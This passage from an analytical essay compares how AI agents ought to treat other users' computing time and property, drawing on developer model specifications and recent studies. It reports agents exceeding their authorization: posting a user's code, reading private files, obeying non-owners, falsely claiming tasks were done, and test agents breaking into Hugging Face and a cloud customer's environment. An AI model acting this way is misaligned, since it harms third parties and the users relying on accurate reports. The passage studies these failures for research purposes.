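For each design, the table shows what Ana's agent, or whoever evaluates it, needs to know about Ben and how the design treats the first two compute cases.

| Design | What it must know about Ben | Case 1: idle hours | Case 2: needed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's boundaries | Which parts of the system are his, and what affects them | Probably misses it | Detects it if the taking is unpredictable |
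| Hooker and Kim's autonomy principle | His plans, his reasons and what he has agreed to | Permits it if he has no plan for the hours | Forbids it |
| Considerate reward with a weight of 1 | His expected future return after each possible act | Takes the hours | Takes the hours |
| Sourbut and colleagues' measures | His gains and losses, on the same scale as Ana's | Counts it as a gain | Counts it as a gain |
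| Mitelut and colleagues' agency preservation | His options, and how they and his goals may change | Penalizes it if options count | Penalizes it |
| London and Heidari's first condition | His resources, characteristics and society | Doesn't rule it out | Doesn't rule it out unless the hours are vital |
| Contracts | Whether he accepts | Requires a deal if the hours are his | Requires a deal if the hours are his |
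| Bharadwaj and colleagues' common policy | Whether his agent chose the same action | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The designs based on welfare require information that Ben may have reason to exaggerate. The designs based on domains also require information. Critch's measure requires a model of what affects what, and Hooker and Kim's principle requires Ana's agent to know why Ben wants his hours, which one might not expect a design based on domains to need.

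The scheduler's records would be simpler to use than either formal design. They show that ten hours are Ben's and whether he has lent any of them, which is enough to settle cases 1 and 2 on the guaranteed-domain account. But the records can be relied on only as far as the operator has authority to assign the hours. They also don't cover anything nobody has assigned, such as heat, delay and the upkeep of a service that others have come to depend on. The formal designs would be more useful there, although someone would still have to decide for each how much of an effect is too much.

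## What current AI agents are told to do and what they do

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, each train their models to follow a long document in ordinary language, not a formula for boundaries or welfare. Each document combines rules about who may decide something with rules about avoiding harm. Both companies admit that their models don't always comply. Recent tests give some idea of how often agents go beyond what people have allowed and how well models judge what belongs to whom.

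### The developers' rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source in a "chain of command". "Root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of the developer who built the application, those of the user, and default guidelines that the context can override. Web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. If Ben's agent sends Ana's agent the message "cancel your job", Ana's agent should therefore treat it as information, not as an order.

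The chain of command is a case of domain reasoning, because an instruction's weight depends on who gave it rather than on how much good it would do. But it only divides up control over the model. It determines whether Ana or the developer decides what Ana's agent does, and leaves open whether either of them may use Ben's hours.

The root rules come closer to protecting Ben. Most of them prohibit things such as contributing to a catastrophe, directly causing physical harm or breaking the law. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. A pure welfare account has no such default, because doing nothing is sometimes the most harmful option.

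One of OpenAI's examples of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when she asks it to clean up her desktop. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask her where appropriate, and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the same aim for agents, which have to fill in the details of a vague task while controlling its side effects. Asking lets the user decide what happens to her files, and taking care with hard-to-reverse actions limits what she can lose if the assistant guesses wrong.

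These rules come from the 27 October 2025 version, and OpenAI has revised the document since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 changes mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a further update on 29 October 2026.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes between the people whose instructions Claude should follow and the people whose interests it should consider. The first group, its principals, consists of Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should then try to fix it the user's way. If it notices other bugs, it should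 point them out but needn't fix them. An operator can't give users more trust than the operator has, just as Ana can't authorize her agent to use Ben's hours.

Other people and their agents are "non-principals". Claude should care about their wellbeing but doesn't represent them. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without arguing for that side's interests. So in case 4, Claude could offer Ben 31 on Ana's behalf even though she would pay far more. It shouldn't pretend that another user has offered the same hours for 20. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, but it doesn't have to follow their instructions.

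| Provision | Developer | Kind of reasoning | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction's authority depends on its source | OpenAI | Domain | Whoever is entitled to direct the model |
| Ask if an action depends on a guess about the user's wishes | OpenAI | Domain | The user |
| Take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse | OpenAI | Welfare | Anyone who would lose by a mistake |
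| Keep to the root rules whatever the instructions | OpenAI | Fixed limits, mostly there to prevent harm | Everyone |
| Respect users' decisions about their own affairs | Anthropic | Domain | The user |
| Consider the user's long-term wellbeing | Anthropic | Welfare | The user |
| Consider the interests of non-principals | Anthropic | Welfare | Third parties |

The domain provisions in the table mostly protect principals, and Ben isn't a principal of Ana's agent. Anthropic's provision on non-principals covers him, but it concerns his interests, which are unaffected in case 1. OpenAI's rule against breaking the law might cover him, although *Hamidi* shows that at least one branch of the law applies only when there is a loss. A model could still reason that Ana can't authorize the use of hours that aren't hers, but it would have to supply that premise itself because these provisions don't state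 it.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules. It thinks rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward people for manipulating the model. The last two conditions fit shared computing time fairly well. Ana's agent knows little about Ben's job and has a task that favours Ana, and Ben's agent has an incentive to exaggerate. Anthropic's reasoning therefore seems to support a fixed rule against using another user's hours without asking.

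### How often agents exceed their authorization

Zhang and colleagues, who described the assistant that deleted promotional emails its user had only asked about, built a test of such behaviour called AuthorizationBench. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its principal hadn't authorized. The cases came from online forums, news reports, legal documents and research. For each one they wrote down

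- what the principal asked for,
- what would count as finishing the task, and
- which particular actions would overstep the authorization.

They then made another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the harm at stake or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286.

In one task, a user wants to know why her code won't compile and allows the agent to consult a forum. In one run, the agent overstepped its authorization by using her account to post a reply containing sensitive code, and then gave her the correct fix.

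The agents worked in an isolated environment that left both the authorized and unauthorized routes open, so they always had technical permission, as Ana's agent does in the compute cases. A simulated user answered if an agent contacted her. She rejected any proposal that went beyond her instructions but never volunteered where the limits were.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses. Each of the 24 configurations had 286 runs, for a total of 6,864. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs. A person checked 100 of them without seeing Opus's verdicts and agreed with Opus in 97 on whether the agent had overstepped.

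Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 per cent of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 per cent, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness (the software around the model). The harness can also affect the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorization in about 14 per cent of runs in two of the harnesses but in 18.9 per cent in Anthropic's.

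Of the 6,327 runs in which an agent finished its task, 1,209 also included an unauthorized action. Across the 24 configurations, completion rates did not correlate with rates of unauthorized action. Some agents overstepped without finishing. Gemini, asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, searched folders outside it and read a private finance file before running out of steps. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with unauthorized actions in 19.3 per cent of runs at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.

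Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks in which the pressure to overstep was either malicious, such as a planted instruction, or an ordinary feature of the work. Agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6 per cent under malicious pressure. Protecting agents only against attackers would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Every task in their benchmark is based on a real case of an agent overstepping, so the benchmark contains more temptation than a typical week of errands. On the other hand, the judge would have missed any overstepping that wasn't listed in advance for each task. The tasks also had a five-minute deadline, and an agent that works all night has more chances to exceed its authorization.

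### What a harm-only test misses

Most safety tests score an agent by the harm it causes. To see what these tests miss, Zhang and colleagues wrote 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would directly damage somebody's safety or privacy. Agents took the unauthorized action in 17.9 per cent of runs where it would cause such damage and 20.8 per cent of runs where it wouldn't. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

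This result doesn't rule out a slight deterrent effect from harm, and harm did seem to deter Gemini, whose rate of overstepping was 17.9 per cent with harm and 24.4 per cent without. But even if the overall difference is real, the prospect of harm reduced overstepping by only about a seventh.

Across the whole benchmark, 36.6 per cent of the overstepping (roughly 480 of some 1,320 runs) happened in tasks without direct harm. A test that checked only for harm would score all 480 runs as safe. For example, an agent added a reaction to the user's own proposed change in a software project, although she hadn't asked it to.

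Someone who cares about domains will count these as failures because they are interferences, even though they are not setbacks. An advocate of net welfare might not count a harmless reaction to a software change as a failure. She should still want to know about it, because an agent that ignores its instructions when nothing is at stake may also ignore them when something is. The paired tasks support that worry, since agents treated the two cases much the same. A test that measures only harm would give the same result for an agent that stayed within its instructions and one that ignored them but happened to cause no harm.

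AuthorizationBench is limited as evidence about latitude because the boundary in each task comes from what the agent's own principal asked for. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether Ana's agent respects Ana's decisions, and an agent could do well at that while treating Ben's hours as available to take.

### Whether asking helps

Agents contacted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6 per cent) and Gemini least often (8.3 per cent). Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they contacted the user, compared with 21.6 per cent of those in which they didn't.

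The agents chose when to ask, so the runs with questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The comparison therefore doesn't show that asking prevents about a third of overstepping. The invented figures below show how the same pattern could arise if asking had no effect. In this example, agents overstep in 10 per cent of tasks with obvious limits and 30 per cent of tasks with hidden limits, whether or not they ask, but they more often notice the need to ask when the limits are obvious.

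| Invented tasks | Runs with a question | Of these, overstepped | Runs without a question | Of these, overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with obvious limits | 60 | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| 100 with hidden limits | 10 | 3 | 90 | 27 |
| Total | 70 | 9 (12.9%) | 130 | 31 (23.8%) |

After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were 0.60 times as high in runs where the agent asked a question as in runs where it didn't. The raw percentages give almost the same ratio, 0.59, so the gap isn't simply due to careful models asking more and overstepping less. The researchers didn't adjust for how obvious each task's limits were, so the figures could overstate how much asking helps, or understate it if agents mostly ask about the hardest tasks.

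Asking the user probably prevented some overstepping, because the simulated user refused every unauthorized action that an agent proposed to her. Even so, agents that asked overstepped in about one run in seven, and a real user may be less reliable. To measure the effect of asking, researchers would have to require agents to ask in a random half of the runs, preferably with real people answering.

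### Owners and non-owners

In AuthorizationBench each agent has one user, but on a shared system an agent also hears from people with no authority over it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six agents their own machines and email accounts and added them to a group chat. Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up, controlled its machine and could change or withdraw its permissions. Anyone else who dealt with the agent was a *non-owner*. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

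Agents followed instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information, damaged systems and used computing resources without limit. They were also vulnerable to people impersonating their owners. In one case, an agent that was supposed to protect a secret disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported that they had completed a task when they hadn't.

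Other attempts failed. Agents refused to help fake an email, resisted manipulation, and in one case stayed within the access they had instead of altering the underlying data directly.

Shapira and colleagues present the study as exploratory. It shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how common they are. The researchers were trying to cause the failures, and the agents had unrestricted control of their machines, which a careful owner might not allow. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than the models in AuthorizationBench.

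In Hohfeld's terms, an owner has powers over her agent that a non-owner lacks. If Ben asks Ana's agent to free some disk space and it deletes her files, it has interfered with her domain at his request. Ben may have done nothing wrong, since he could reasonably assume the agent would refuse anything Ana hadn't allowed. This readiness to comply also undermines bargaining between agents, because an agent that agrees to whatever anyone asks can quickly give away its owner's hours.

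### Judging whose thing it is

An agent can respect Ben's domain only if it can tell what that domain includes. The scheduler's records show which computing time is his, but other things have no such record. For example, if Ana supplies the data for a new model and Ben writes the program that trains it, each has some claim to the model.

*Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports how 108 people in China and 24 model configurations judged 42 ownership disputes. In several disputes, one person makes something, such as a grass rabbit, an iron sword or a gold necklace, out of another's material. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants, giving more to those whose claims they judged stronger. Every model configuration answered each question five times.

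To compare two answers, the researchers measured what share of the points they had in common. If you give the maker of the sword all 100 points and somebody else gives her 70, then 30 points would have to move to make the answers match, so their similarity is 0.7. On average, similarity was

- 0.700 between two people,
- 0.698 between a person and a model, and
- 0.829 between two models.

A model resembled the average person about as much as another person did, but models resembled one another much more. Models converged on a single judgement in 28 of the 42 disputes, and people in 18. Models formed distinct camps in 5 disputes, and people in 14.

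A model's answer can be close to the average of people's answers without matching a view that any of them hold. In a dispute between two partners over a tent, one group of people gave the original buyer all 100 points and another gave her 51. The models gave her around 70, which neither group chose. In another dispute, someone uncovers a piece of amber, a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and a second person finds it. Most people gave the second person all the points, while the models split into groups that gave him 40 and 70.

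As in the amber example, models generally tend to divide ownership more evenly than people do. Xiao and colleagues measured this with a score that is 0 when one claimant gets all the points and 1 when everyone gets the same number. The average was 0.79 for models and 0.51 for people. With two claimants, those scores correspond to splits of about 76 to 24 and 89 to 11.

Split ownership is hard to reconcile with guaranteed domains, because a split of 76 to 24 doesn't tell an agent whose consent it needs. If the agent seeks consent from everyone with a share, people with small shares can block things that the main owner considers hers alone. If it gives her claim only three-quarters of full weight, it may decide that someone else's gain outweighs her refusal. The study asked agents about ownership but didn't observe them acting on their answers, so it can't show which they would do.

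Models and people also responded differently to the details of the disputes. As the material became more valuable, from grass to gold, people gave the maker 43 fewer points and models gave her 21 fewer. In another set of disputes, as others increasingly treated a later holder as the owner, models gave him 16 more points and people gave him about 4 fewer. A model that responds this way might conclude that a disk on a cluster belonged to Carla because everyone was used to her using it, even if Ben had never given it up. However, the disputes in each set differed in several ways at once, so value and recognition may not be the only causes.

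The people in this study were all from an online sample in China, and people elsewhere may judge some of these disputes differently. The agreement among models is likely to matter wherever they are used. It could prevent quarrels, because Ana's agent and Ben's agent would usually agree on who owned something. But Ana and Ben might not share that view, and neither agent would alert them to the disagreement. Most of the agents would also make the same mistake about ownership, just as identical agents all misjudge the same clean-up.

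An agent that knows who owns something may still interfere with it if it gives ownership little weight. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports that keeping agents off a peer's resources removed most but not all of the harm, and that models which declined to interfere cited harm and fairness (about 88 per cent) much more often than ownership or scope (about 28 per cent). The reasons a model gives may not determine its behaviour. In the study of welfare regard, for instance, Claude rarely mentioned the labels that affected whom it helped. But an agent that holds back only to avoid harm has little reason to leave Ben's hours alone in case 1, where taking them does not harm him.

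### Agents inside other organisations' systems

The most serious examples come from outside these studies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT), the agents also reached an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, including the isolated environment where that customer runs code.

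OpenAI had loosened some of the restrictions on harmful behaviour for the test, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary use. It does show that an agent can affect people who have no connection with its task. Neither Hugging Face nor Modal's customer was a principal of these agents, and OpenAI had no authority over either's systems to pass on to them.

On the guaranteed-domain account, the agents interfered with both organisations as soon as they got in, regardless of what they did next. On the net-welfare account, we would also need to know what harm the intrusions did and what anyone gained from them. The agents' progress in a test was probably not worth the trouble to the organisations they broke into.

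The accounts may not differ much in practice, even where they seem to disagree, as when an agent enters a company's system, changes nothing and leaves, like the stranger who naps in your bed. A company that discovers an intruder can't know that nothing has changed until it has searched its records, replaced its passwords and perhaps warned its customers. If the investigation costs 50 and the intruder gained 5, the visit produced a net loss of 45, although the agent damaged nothing. Ben is in a better position in case 1, because he can see in the scheduler's log exactly which two hours Ana's agent used.
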